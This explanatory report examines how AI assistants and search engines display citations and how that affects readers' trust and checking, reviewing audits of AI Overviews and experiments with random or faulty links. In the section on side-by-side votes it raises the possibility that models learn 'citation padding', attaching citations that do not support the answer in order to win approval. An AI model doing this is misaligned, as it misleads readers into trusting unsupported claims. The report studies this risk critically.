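# How the presentation of links, citations and previews affects trust in AI answers

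## How AI answers show their sources

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and AI search engines such as Perplexity answer questions in prose, and most of them attach links to web pages. Each link is a citation, a pointer from a statement in the answer to a source that supposedly supports it. A citation usually appears as a citation marker, which is a small number, an icon or the name of a website, often at the end of a sentence. In many products, resting the pointer on the marker opens a hover card, a small panel with details of the source such as the page's title. Clicking the marker opens the page.

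An ordinary search engine gives people a list of pages to read themselves. An AI answer comes from a language model, a program that composes text from patterns in its training data and any documents it receives with the question. Because the program can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one, readers need a way to check its answers, and most products offer citations. An answer with ten citations also looks researched, even to someone who opens none of them. AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, reach more than two billion people, according to a company figure repeated in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). The presentation of citations may affect how much these readers believe an answer, whether they check it, and how easily a wrong answer or a harmful link deceives them.

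### How a link gets into an answer

A model may retrieve pages before it writes and then cite them. The application around the model may instead search for supporting pages after the answer is written, or the model may produce a web address from memory. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) sorts 134 research papers in a similar way. Among the methods that use outside documents, 58% retrieve them before writing and 18% search for them afterwards. Most of the rest use documents that the user supplies with the question.

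According to Google's developer documentation, Gemini first determines whether a search would help answer the question. If so, it writes one or more search queries and composes its answer from the results. The answer comes with a record of which pages support which passages. The model in OpenAI's equivalent tool can also answer without searching. OpenAI distinguishes the pages the model consulted from the pages the answer cites. The list of consulted pages is often longer, so the citations may show readers only some of the pages the model consulted.

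Other links come from a search run after the answer is written. In 2024 Gemini had a button for double-checking a response, which ran a Google search on the finished text. Green highlighting meant that the search had found similar content, and orange meant that it had found content that probably differed. Google warned on its help page that the link beside a green passage was "not necessarily" what Gemini had used to write it. Such a link can show that something on the web supports a statement, but not where the statement came from. On its current help page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, Google says the links may include content "related to parts of" the response, which could describe either sources Gemini used or pages found afterward.

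Citations added after an answer is written are not necessarily worse than those produced with it. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared four methods that cite while writing with four that add citations to a finished draft. They used four datasets and, in nearly all tests, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. On FEVER, a large collection of factual claims to verify, citing while writing scored 94% for correct citations but supplied only 27% of the sources the answers should have cited. Adding citations afterwards scored 75% for correctness and supplied 74% of the sources. (The correctness score is supposed to penalise missing sources, so the 94% is hard to reconcile with the 27%.) On ALCE, a set of open questions, the more advanced method of adding citations afterwards did better on both measures. Human judges found every claim properly backed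 in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards, against 69% of the others. Percentages from such a small model are a poor guide to current products, but the comparison suggests that a source found after a statement is written can still support it.

An address that a model writes from memory is the weakest of the three. The model generates it from patterns in its training data, like any other text, without opening a page. The address may be right, out of date, or one that never existed. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports the best-known early figures on bad addresses, from a test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism in February 2025. Each tool had to identify the same 200 news articles from excerpts. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, and 154 citations in Grok 3's 200 answers led to error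 pages. The Tow Center did not establish how each bad address arose, and newer products have since replaced all eight tools.

The three kinds of link look alike on screen. Readers cannot tell from a numbered marker whether the model read the page, the application found it later, or anyone has ever opened it.

### Who controls what the reader sees

The model, the application and the linked page each contribute to a citation. In the process described in OpenAI's guide to citation formatting, the developer gives the model source material in pieces, each labelled with a short identifier. As the model writes, it inserts a coded marker containing the identifier of the piece that supports the sentence. The application then finds these markers in the raw text, looks up each identifier, and either replaces the marker with a link or deletes it.

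Under this arrangement the model never has to write a web address, and an application can discard any identifier that is not on its list. This prevents invented addresses, but the model still chooses which identifier goes with which sentence. If it chooses the wrong one, the marker looks exactly like a correct one. OpenAI recommends citable pieces of roughly a paragraph. When a citation points to a whole document, the reader has to search for the passage, while a citation to exact lines is harder for the model to get right.

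Google provides citations as data and gives developers "complete control" over how to display them. In an example from its documentation, the sentence saying that Spain won the Euro 2024 football championship comes with an Al Jazeera URL, the start and end positions of the supported passage, and a title, which in this case is only the name of the site. xAI, the company behind Grok, also provides a URL, a position and a label for each citation, and gives a source the same number each time it recurs. OpenAI gives developers less freedom, because interfaces that show its web results must present the citations as prominent, clickable links within the text. Even so, two applications can receive the same answer with the same sources and display it quite differently, one with bare numbers and the other with a row of cards.

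When a model writes a link directly into its answer, it supplies both the text the reader sees and the address the link opens. The two can differ, so a link labeled "official guidance" can open a personal blog.

The linked page supplies its own title, and often a description and an image. Website owners write these details, so a hover card may describe a page in its owner's terms. Preview cards, the boxes that stand in for links on social platforms, usually get their contents the same way. Nothing in this process requires anyone to check that the page supports the sentence that cites it. OpenAI advises developers to validate citations before displaying them, but readers cannot tell from a citation marker whether a developer has done so.

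### The formats in use

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) cataloged the reference formats in nine systems: ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Hunyuan, Mistral, Perplexity and Qwen. They put 30 questions to each system and collected 270 answers with 1,517 different references. One of them classified screenshots of the answers along five dimensions, and the two resolved any disagreements together. A system can appear under several options in the same row.

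| Dimension | Number of systems, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Placement on the screen | in the text 9, sidebar 6, footer 5, header 2 |
| Position relative to the answer | woven into it 7, before it 2, after it 2 |
| Data shown for each source | web address 8, icon 7, text 7, number 5 |
| Components | button 6, dropdown list 5, tooltip 5, popover 4, card 3 |
| Interactions | click 9, hover 7, highlight 3 |

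Tooltips and popovers are small panels that give more details about a source, and a popover holds a richer preview. In this report, a hover card is a tooltip or popover that opens under the pointer, and "highlight" means selecting text to cite or quote it.

All nine systems put references in the text and let the reader click on something, but they differ in how much a reader can learn without clicking. A bare number gives no information about the source. An icon or site name lets the reader recognise a familiar publisher, and a hover card can add the page title. A sidebar has room for more detail, but it separates the source from the sentence, so the reader has to match the two. Ouyang and Narechania describe a similar trade-off for designers, in which references in the text are easier to find but can clutter it, while a sidebar or footer keeps the answer readable but makes the references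 less noticeable.

The number of references also varied. DeepSeek averaged 2.1 per answer, Hunyuan 4.0 and ChatGPT 9.5. Claude always gave ten, which Ouyang and Narechania attribute to a fixed setting in the product. If they are right, the number of references in an answer can reflect a developer's choice rather than the amount of evidence for the answer. The researchers also watched 12 students use the nine systems, and the students seldom hovered over or clicked on a reference.

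The inventory dates from 1–7 July 2025, and several of these interfaces have changed since. In February 2026 Google began showing groups of links in a pop-up when desktop users hover over them in its AI answers, and made link icons more prominent, according to Search Engine Roundtable. Further changes followed in May, when Google promised more links "right next to the relevant text" and a hover preview with the site name or page title, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Improves Links Within AI Mode & AI Overviews In 5 Ways*. PPC Land noted that links had previously tended to appear at the end of the answer or in a separate panel.

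### Trust, reliance and checking

Researchers measure several different things when they ask whether a format "works", including trust, reliance and checking. For example, a visitor asks an assistant whether a museum opens on Mondays, and it answers yes, with a marker that points to the museum's own website. Trust is how far a reader says they believe an answer, which the visitor might rate as 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Reliance is acting on an answer or adopting it, regardless of how much the reader says they trust it. The visitor relies on the answer by travelling to the museum on Monday, and checks it by opening the museum's page before setting out.

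Suppose the page gives Monday as the closing day. The visitor's trust and reliance were both high, but the reliance was misplaced. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, and a single check would have achieved it here. People can also rely on an answer without trusting it much, as when someone in a hurry acts on an answer they would rate at only 3.

A checking rate needs a stated denominator, such as answers or citations. If a reader gets one answer with ten citations and opens one of them, the checking rate is 100% of answers but 10% of citations.

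A further measure is discrimination, the average trust in answers with valid citations minus the average trust in answers with invalid ones:

*D* = *T*(valid) − *T*(invalid)

A citation is valid here if the cited page supports the statement. Discrimination is readers' average trust rating for answers with valid citations minus their average for answers with invalid ones. If the averages are 5.0 and 4.6, discrimination is 0.4. A value of zero means that readers' trust does not depend on whether the citations are valid.

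A format can raise trust without raising discrimination, and some simple algebra shows why. Let *c* be the share of readers who open the source. The others cannot tell a valid citation from an invalid one, so they give both kinds of answer the same average rating, *t*. Readers who do check give an average of *h* when the page supports the statement and *l* when it does not. Then:

*T*(valid) = (1 − *c*)*t* + *ch*

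*T*(invalid) = (1 − *c*)*t* + *cl*

*D* = *c*(*h* − *l*)

The rating *t* cancels out. Suppose that one reader in ten checks, *h* is 6 and *l* is 2, so discrimination is 0.4. If a more polished design raises *t* from 4 to 5, average trust rises by 0.9 points for both kinds of answer, and discrimination stays at 0.4. If the polish also leads half of the checkers to stop checking, discrimination falls to 0.2, while average trust remains well above its original level.

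The algebra does not account for readers who may notice a problem without opening the source, for instance when the marker beside a medical claim names a shop. A format that shows the publisher, or better still the relevant passage, could therefore raise discrimination even if nobody clicks. A format that only makes the marker more attractive cannot help in this way.

### How often the cited page supports the claim

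Readers' ability to tell valid citations from invalid ones matters more when invalid citations are common. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending queries and collected the 7,583 AI Overviews that appeared. They used a language model to split the overviews into single factual claims and compare each claim with the text of the cited pages. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support. No cited page mentioned the point in 7.0% of all claims, a cited page contradicted the claim in 2.7%, and the cited pages conflicted with one another in 1.4%. About 42% of the overviews they could check had no unsupported claims.

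Two people reviewed a sample of 100 of the model's verdicts and, after discussion, agreed with 98. Missing or changed pages create more uncertainty. The researchers did not collect the social media and video posts that some overviews cited. If such posts supported every doubtful claim in those overviews, the unsupported share would drop to about 5.3%. Weather figures and school closures also counted as unsupported when the page had changed before the researchers captured it. However, the test leniently passed a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if the marker next to the claim pointed to a different page.

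A later audit of health answers gave a much worse result. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026, *Does the Citation Matter?*) put 3,611 questions to Google from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. HallOumi, a program that checks whether a document supports a statement, found support for only 47.1% of the cited statements it could score. HallOumi was stricter than human coders, and after correcting for this the team estimated the share at 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

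Agnoli and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and the 11% mainly to harder questions and a different checking program. Harder questions cannot explain much of the gap, because the share of claims that HallOumi judged supported in their own sample fell only from 52.2% for the least complex questions to 46.3% for the most complex, and restricting the analysis to short questions left the main conclusions unchanged. The focus on health cannot explain much either, since Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims in their own, much smaller, health category. The method of checking probably accounts for more. Oumi, the company that developed HallOumi, tested AI Overviews in early 2026 with short factual questions and also found a low support rate, 67% of claims. The unsupported share in AI Overviews therefore ranges from roughly a tenth to more than two fifths, depending on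 the questions, the checker, and whether a claim must match its own citation or any citation in the answer.

AI answers can become more accurate without becoming better sourced. When Google moved AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, accuracy in Oumi's test improved, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%, The Decoder reported. Google objected that the test's question set contains errors, according to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*. The objection mainly affects the accuracy figures, because Oumi tested support by comparing each answer with its linked pages, not with the answer key.

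In the health audit, Agnoli and colleagues also found no relationship between how well an overview's citations supported its claims and how well the overview met the physicians' criteria for accuracy and completeness (a rank correlation of .01). Overviews without citations scored 40.4% on those criteria, and overviews with citations scored 39.2%. Gemini may have written the answers largely from its training data, or the system may have looked for matching pages afterwards, but the audit could not distinguish between these explanations. Readers who favoured the overviews whose citations best supported their claims would not have got more accurate medical advice.

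## Experiments with real, random and broken citations

In March 2024 two research teams independently tested whether citations increase people's trust in AI answers and whether the citations' quality matters. Both assigned participants to formats at random, so a difference in average trust between groups should reflect the format rather than the kind of person who prefers it. Citations raised trust a little in both experiments. Random citations appeared to raise it less than relevant ones in one experiment, while a single faulty link made no detectable difference in the other.

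### Answers to people's own questions

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 paid participants through the website Prolific for *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. Each participant typed ten questions of their own into a web page and rated their trust in each answer on a slider from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers with GPT-4, and the page cut them to at most three sentences.

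Each participant saw zero, one or five citations per question, the same number for all ten questions. Each citation was a plain numeral that showed a web address when the participant hovered over it. For 110 of the 197 people who saw citations, the addresses came from a Google search on the text of the finished answer. The other 87 saw addresses that the search had found for earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the distance to the moon could cite a page about tax.

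The paper calls the first set of citations "valid", but nobody checked whether the pages supported the answers. They were search results added after each answer was complete, and some probably did not support it, so "relevant" is a more accurate label. The search also caused a short delay that the group without citations did not have, although this seems unlikely to have raised trust.

Answers scored 7.73 on average without citations, 8.10 with one citation, and 8.17 with five. The gains of 0.37 and 0.44 points are each less than a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings spread.

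Ding and colleagues had expected five citations to do better than one, but the difference of 0.07 was far from significant. They suggest that a single citation may be enough to reassure people. The format may also have mattered, because five numerals in a row take up little more space than one, and readers learn nothing about the sources until they hover over the numerals. We cannot conclude from this result whether five named publishers would persuade people more than one.

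### The net effect of a random citation

Ding and colleagues also ran a regression to separate the effect of having a citation from the effect of its being random. It controls for age, gender, education, race, politics, type of area and whether participants had heard of ChatGPT. Its two main terms are:

change in trust = 0.394 × (has a citation) − 0.268 × (citation is random)

Each bracket is 1 if its description applies and 0 otherwise. A relevant citation adds 0.394 points. Both terms apply to a random citation, so it adds 0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126 points, about a third as much as a relevant one.

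The abstract of the published version, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, describes a significant increase in trust that "held true even when the citations were random". The net effect of random citations is positive, but the paper reports no significance test for it. A rough calculation from the reported standard errors and group sizes gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.06 to 0.31, which includes zero. The unadjusted averages support the claim more strongly. Answers with citations scored 0.41 points higher than answers without, while the regression implies a gap of 0.28. If random citations lowered trust by the same 0.268 points in the unadjusted data, their net gain would be about 0.26.

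All of these figures look more precise than they are. The analysis of variance, which compares the groups' averages, counts 3,040 answers as if each came from a different person, and the regression code makes no adjustment for repeated ratings either. Somebody who is generous with the first answer will often be generous with the next nine. Ignoring this makes the standard errors too small by a factor of roughly

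√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of ratings per person and *ρ* is the correlation between two ratings by the same person. With ten ratings each, the gain from a relevant citation would stay significant at the 5% level unless *ρ* exceeded about 0.43. The penalty for a random citation would lose significance once *ρ* exceeded about 0.16. The paper does not report *ρ*, but 0.16 is a low bar for ratings by the same person. The evidence that citations raise trust is therefore fairly sturdy, while the evidence that random ones raise it less is fragile.

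### Who checked, and what a check was

Participants checked citations in 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had them. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 (42%) checked at least once, and they did so for a little over two of their ten answers on average.

The experiment counted hovering over a citation as a "check". Hovering showed the web address, which could reveal that a link was off-topic but not whether the page supported the answer. Some hovers may also have been accidental. This complicates one of the clearer results, that 59 of the 101 people with five citations checked at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 people with one. People with five citations had more to look at if they were curious, but also more chances to hover over one by accident.

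Men, liberals and people in cities checked more often than others. The type of question made no significant difference, and participants did not check less as they worked through their ten questions.

### Trust as the absence of monitoring

Ding and colleagues expected people who checked to report less trust. They based this on a philosophical account of trust as "anti-monitoring", which *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, by Ferrario and Loi, sets out in detail. On this account, trusting someone means being willing to rely on them with little or no supervision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who trusts accepts some risk that the other party will fail them. Monitoring can reduce that risk, and past a certain threshold more monitoring may mean less trust.

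Ding and colleagues combined this account with the principle of social proof, the idea that people are influenced by what others appear to endorse. A citation should raise trust because it looks like an endorsement and lets readers check the answer. But readers who do check are monitoring the answer, so they presumably trust it less.

Participants checked citations more often when they gave lower trust ratings, which fits this prediction. The abstract describes "a significant decrease in trust when participants checked the citations", which could suggest that checking lowered trust, but the regression used trust to predict checking. Participants chose whether to check, so doubtful readers may have checked more. A strange-looking answer could also have caused both the low rating and the check.

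Gordon (2022), in *When Monitoring Facilitates Trust*, distinguishes two claims. The strong claim is that monitoring and trusting are incompatible by definition, so parents who watch their babysitter on a video feed are not trusting her while they watch. The moderate claim is that monitoring tends to erode trust. Gordon argues that even the moderate claim is too general, using the example of a couple recovering from an affair. The betrayed partner has no reason to accept promises, and only concrete evidence that the affair is over, which monitoring can supply, can begin to restore trust.

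If the strong claim is right, checking and low trust are linked almost by definition, so we can learn little from the link about what citations do. The moderate claim is easier to test because the number of citations was assigned at random. People with five citations were more than twice as likely to check as people with one, yet their average trust was slightly higher. Ratings also did not fall significantly for the answers that followed a check. Neither result suggests that checking lowered trust, although five citations may have raised trust in some other way that offset a small loss.

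Applying the theory to a paid survey is also a problem because participants received two dollars whether the answers were right or wrong, so they risked nothing by believing a false one. A participant who never hovered may have trusted the answer completely or may not have cared. The experiment measured trust as a rating and did not measure reliance.

Ferrario and Loi argue that explanations of how an AI system reaches its output do not contribute to the user's trust, but may contribute to the public's trust in a person and a system working together. For example, patients may trust a doctor who uses medical AI precisely because the doctor does not trust it completely. Citations differ from these explanations, but could work the same way for someone who receives an AI answer from a colleague and knows that the colleague opened the sources.

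### The same answers with sound and faulty links

In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) draw on a much larger experiment that two of them ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They still cite it as a 2025 preprint. From 20 March to 2 April 2024, the researchers tested 4,927 participants from Prolific, selected to match US adults in age, gender and ethnicity. They had preregistered their hypotheses and main analysis.

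Everyone read the same nine answers to queries about public issues such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The researchers had collected the answers in January 2024 from the feature that became Google's AI Overviews. Differences between the groups therefore could not come from one group asking easier questions or getting better answers, as they could in the experiment by Ding and colleagues.

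One group saw the plain text of the answers, labeled as AI-generated. A second group saw the text with its clickable reference links. A third saw the plain text with colored highlighting, a fourth saw it with a rating from other users, and a fifth saw it after a short explanation of how AI search works. The last group saw the text formatted as an ordinary search result and was told that AI had not written it.

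After each answer, participants rated on a seven-point scale how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was. The measure of trust was the average of these five ratings, with the bias rating reversed. Participants also rated their willingness to share the answer with a friend. The table compares each group with the one that saw plain AI answers.

| Change to the plain AI answer | Trust | *p* | Willingness to share | *p* |
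|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference links | +0.091 | 0.030 | +0.121 | 0.044 |
| Ordinary search format | +0.043 | 0.272 | +0.141 | 0.024 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | −0.157 | <0.01 | −0.179 | 0.002 |
| Rating from other users | +0.018 | 0.640 | +0.022 | 0.676 |
| Explanation of AI search | −0.011 | 0.766 | +0.011 | 0.852 |

The *p* values come from a test in which the researchers reshuffled the group assignments 500 times and counted how often chance alone produced an effect as large as the one observed. The main regression gives much smaller *p* values, below 0.001, for both effects of links, but it treats the 44,343 sets of ratings as independent, so the reshuffling test is the safer guide. That test implies that the 95% interval for the effect of links on trust is very roughly 0.01 to 0.17.

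Links therefore raised trust, but by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, or about 0.08 standard deviations. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, a relevant citation raised trust by about twice as much, measured in standard deviations. The MIT researchers present the difference between AI answers and ordinary search results as a gap in trust, but it appears clearly only in willingness to share.

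#### One faulty link among others

To test the effect of link validity, the researchers replaced one link in each of seven of the nine answers. Five answers got a broken link, and two got a working link to an irrelevant page. Each participant in the group with links saw the faulty version of three of the seven answers, chosen at random, and the original version of the other four. The researchers could therefore compare each participant's responses to faulty and original answers, which makes the test more precise.

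A faulty link lowered trust by 0.021 points (standard error 0.014) and willingness to share by 0.008 points (standard error 0.026), but neither effect is significant. The results were similar for broken and irrelevant links, though the estimate for irrelevant links is imprecise because it rests on two answers. Together with the overall effect of links, these figures suggest that an answer with a faulty link kept about four fifths of the gain in trust from having links.

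Aral and colleagues summarize this by saying that citations increased trust "even when those links and citations were incorrect or hallucinated". This summary is fair as long as readers know that only one link in each answer was bad. The experiment did not include answers in which every link was faulty, which Ding and colleagues tested in their random condition.

The researchers did not alter the remaining two answers, because Google's originals already had problems. One, about government policy to fight inflation, included measures for fighting deflation and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". The other recommended a vaccine booster for people aged 19 to 26, but the page it cited gave a much wider age range. The researchers excluded both answers from the comparison of sound and faulty links.

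#### Who responded, and on which topics

Links raised trust more among people with less education and people who did not work in technology. Aral and colleagues conclude that these groups are more vulnerable to errors in AI search. Links also raised trust more among Democrats than among Republicans. How often people used generative AI made no significant difference. The researchers ran the same analysis separately in each subgroup, so the comparisons between subgroups are less certain than the overall effect, which is itself small.

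Links significantly raised trust in answers about jobs lost to AI, civilian oversight of the police, and inflation, but not in answers about gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. A separate test confirmed that the effect on trust varied by topic, but showed no clear variation in the effect on willingness to share. People may have firmer views on gun control than on police oversight, which would make a link less likely to change their minds, though this explanation fits vaccines and taxes less well.

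The inflation result is the most troubling of these. Links made people more confident in an answer that confused inflation with deflation, even though the title of one cited article revealed the mistake.

#### Clicks and time

Participants who saw links made 0.33 more clicks per page than those who saw plain answers, and spent about six seconds longer on a page that typically took around 50 seconds. The click count includes clicks to enter ratings, but the plain answers had no links, so at least some of the extra clicks probably opened sources. The extra effort faded over later answers. Faulty links did not change the number of clicks or the time spent.

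Across all the groups that saw AI answers, people who trusted an answer more clicked slightly more and spent slightly less time on the page. Most of these groups had no links to open, so their clicks cannot count as checks and do not contradict the finding by Ding and colleagues that people checked less when they trusted more.

### Warnings and approval ratings

The highlighting in the MIT experiment resembled the double-check feature that Gemini offered in 2024. Green marked statements with valid references, and orange marked claims for which the researchers had found conflicting evidence online. Some answers showed both colors, and others showed only orange.

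Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points on average, more than links raised it. Showing only the orange warnings lowered trust by 0.338 points compared with showing both colors. The researchers report that both versions reduced trust. But if each appeared about half the time, the two estimates imply that answers with both colors scored about the same as answers without highlighting, and that nearly all of the loss came from answers with only warnings.

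Lower trust may be appropriate, since the orange marked claims that deserved some doubt. But trust differed greatly between the versions with and without green, even though the conflicting evidence was the same in both. This suggests that people responded to the overall impression as well as to the individual warnings. Participants also spent about five seconds less per page when they saw highlighting, which suggests that the warnings did not prompt closer reading. Aral and colleagues nevertheless recommend that AI search products highlight the confidence level of each claim, citing other research in which such signals reduced overreliance.

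Each answer came with a sentence giving the percentage of users who had found AI information on the topic helpful. The researchers invented these ratings, drawing a random number between 65 and 95 for positive ratings and between 5 and 35 for negative ones, regardless of the answer's quality. Trust was 0.213 points lower with a negative rating than with a positive one, and willingness to share was 0.286 points lower.

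The invented ratings test social proof more directly than citations do. If positive and negative ratings appeared equally often, a positive one raised trust by about 0.12 points over a plain answer, much the same as adding links. The difference in trust between positive and negative ratings was about ten times the difference between sound and faulty links. However, participants could read the percentage at a glance, but had to open a link to find out it was faulty.

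### Why validity may not change average trust

An average can hide a strong reaction among the few people who check. If one reader in ten checks, and those who check rate an answer with a valid citation one point higher than an answer with an invalid one, the formula for discrimination, *D* = *c*(*h* − *l*), gives:

*D* = 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

On the ten-point scale that Ding and colleagues used, an experiment would need more than 8,000 independent ratings in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1. They had about 1,000 ratings in each group, and those were not independent.

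The MIT experiment was more precise, but its design diluted the effect further, because a reader who opened one link could easily miss the faulty one. Suppose that an answer has three links, one of them faulty, and that each reader who checks opens one at random. Only a third of these readers find the problem:

*D* = 0.1 × ⅓ × 1 ≈ 0.03

The measured difference was 0.021, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.05. This result is compatible with readers taking off a full point whenever they find a bad link, if few readers check the links.

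It is less compatible with that reaction if checking was common. If the 0.33 extra clicks per page mean that readers opened a link in a third of the answers, the same calculation gives a difference of 0.11, well outside the interval. Readers who found a faulty link must then have reacted only mildly, perhaps because they blamed the website for a broken link rather than the answer. Either explanation remains possible, because the click counts do not show how many clicks opened links or whether a few people made most of the clicks.

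A small pilot study suggests that people who check sources may react strongly when a source doesn't match the answer. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park gave six people quiz questions with AI answers, half of them wrong, and a button for viewing the source. They measured whether participants adopted the answer as their own, which is reliance and not just trust. When participants opened the source, they adopted 58% of answers if it matched and 16% if it was unrelated. Across all answers, whether or not participants opened the source, the figures were 60% and 55%.

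Unopened sources can explain only part of the drop from a gap of 42 percentage points to one of 5. Participants opened the source for half of the answers, so the overall gap should have been about 21 points if the type of source made no difference when unopened. For the totals to fit, participants would have had to adopt almost every answer with an unrelated source they had not opened, but only 62% of answers with a matching source they had not opened. The two kinds of answer looked the same before anyone clicked, so that difference is probably chance, and six participants are too few for a firm conclusion.

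If validity has so little effect mainly because of dilution, getting more readers to open the sources should help. Aral and colleagues propose a habit of opening at least two primary sources before deciding on health, money, law or civic matters. That would raise the checking rate only among people who adopt the habit, and they may well be the people who already check.

### Why random citations still scored lower

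In Ding and colleagues' experiment, answers with random citations scored 0.268 points below those with relevant ones, even though participants checked fewer than one answer in ten. This difference is harder to explain because unchecked answers dilute the effect of checking. For checking alone to produce it, participants would have had to rate the checked answers with random citations about 2.7 points lower than answers with relevant ones.

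Participants' checks of random citations explain only about a quarter of the observed difference. Answers with random citations that participants checked averaged 7.55, only about 0.7 points below the average that the other figures imply for relevant citations. A reduction of 0.7 points in a tenth of the answers lowers the overall average by 0.07. Even a quarter may be an overestimate, since people who check tend to give lower ratings anyway.

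One bad citation might have made participants suspicious of all later answers, which would affect far more answers than the ones they checked. If 42% of participants checked at least once, and on average half of their answers came after the first check, this suspicion would affect about a fifth of all answers. Ratings of those answers would have to fall by about 1.3 points to explain the difference.

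Ding and colleagues expected trust to fall after participants saw a random citation. They compared ratings of the three answers before a check with ratings of the three answers after it, and found no significant change. Probably fewer than 40 people in the random group checked a citation, so the test could have missed a small decline, but it should have detected one of 1.3 points.

The MIT researchers looked for the same effect in a larger sample. Participants paid most attention to the first answer, so a faulty link there was most likely to damage trust in the rest. Among the 785 people who saw links, those who got a faulty link in the first answer gave ratings only 0.024 points lower across all nine answers, with a standard error of 0.031. If anything, they were slightly more willing to share the answers.

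Participants with random citations also checked them less than participants with relevant ones did. The numerals looked identical until someone hovered over them, so random citations could not have put people off before that. Participants who saw an irrelevant address may have decided that the other citations were not worth checking. That would explain why they checked less even if they trusted the answers just as much, but it would not explain the lower ratings.

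The groups may have differed from the start. The 87 people in one group and the 110 in the other asked their own questions, and the kind of question affected the ratings. Factual questions scored 0.37 points higher than others, and political questions 0.31 points higher, differences as large as the penalty for random citations. A few more factual questions or a few more generous raters among the 110 people could account for part of the gap. Even a modest correlation between each person's ratings would make the penalty statistically insignificant, so chance is at least as good an explanation as any reaction to the citations.

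## Votes on AI answers with more or fewer citations

In a side-by-side vote, a person reads two AI answers to the same question and picks the better one. The votes measure preference, which is not the same as trust or reliance. Researchers and companies use them to rank AI models, and developers use similar votes to train models. If voters like citations for their own sake, models could learn citation padding, which means adding citations to please people, whether or not the cited pages support the answer.

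The largest collection of public votes suggests that people prefer answers with more citations. But in votes by scientific researchers, extra citations help an answer very little or even hurt it.

### How votes become scores

Most rankings of this kind use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives every AI model a strength, *β*, and predicts the chance that model A's answer beats model B's:

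*P*(A wins) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*β*A − *β*B))

A model wins half the time against an equally strong model and about 73% of the time against one whose strength is 1 lower. The ranking is based on the strengths that make the actual votes most probable.

To study citations, researchers add a term to the difference in strength:

*P*(A wins) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*β*A − *β*B + *γd*))

Here *d* is how many more citations A's answer has than B's, measured in standard deviations, and *γ* is the coefficient estimated from the votes. A positive *γ* means answers with more citations win more often than the models' strengths alone would predict. The equation accounts for good models citing more, but *γ* can still include the effect of anything else that accompanies citations, such as longer answers.

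### The public's votes

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where anyone could put questions to two anonymous AI models with web search. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, the researchers collected 24,069 conversations with 13 models, and 12,652 votes. The answers had clickable citations in the text and an expandable list of references.

The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209. When two equally strong models compete, an answer with one standard deviation more citations therefore has about a 55% chance of winning, up from 50%. This equals about 36 points on the site's leaderboard, roughly the gap between the first and fourth models. The effect was largest when users asked for analysis and was not significant when they asked for practical guidance.

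The type of source mattered less. With the number of citations held constant, the coefficients were 0.073 for technology sites, 0.061 for blogs and community sites, 0.057 for social media and −0.071 for Wikipedia. Each of these would change an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even vote by less than two percentage points. After reading some of the losing answers, Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for questions about current events.

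The researchers also examined whether the cited pages supported the answers. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to split the answers in about 800 conversations into claims and compare each claim with the page it cited. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, so either kind would raise an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even vote from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

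The sample is too small to establish Miroyan and colleagues' conclusion that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. With about 800 votes, each coefficient would have a standard error of roughly 0.07, and the true difference between the two coefficients could be as large as 0.2 in either direction. For some of the irrelevant citations, the page also covered a related subject or the answer went only slightly beyond the page's content, so a voter could open the page and still overlook the problem.

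Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational, because they did not assign citations to answers at random. They did randomize citation style, showing either each company's own format or a standard one, but the style made no significant difference to the votes.

### Researchers' votes

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a similar site for questions about scientific literature. Most of the early votes came from 102 researchers, each with at least two publications and an hour of training. The two models in each comparison received the same passages from scientific papers and had to answer in plain text, without bold type or bullet points.

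The coefficient for the number of citations was only 0.039, which would raise an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even vote from 50% to 51%. Whether the citations supported the answer mattered much more. In 3,000 votes for which a language model classified the citations, the coefficient was 0.155 for supporting citations and −0.154 for irrelevant or contradictory ones. More supporting citations would raise the chance of winning an even vote to about 54%, while more irrelevant or contradictory ones would lower it to 46%. The sample is large enough to make this difference fairly reliable.

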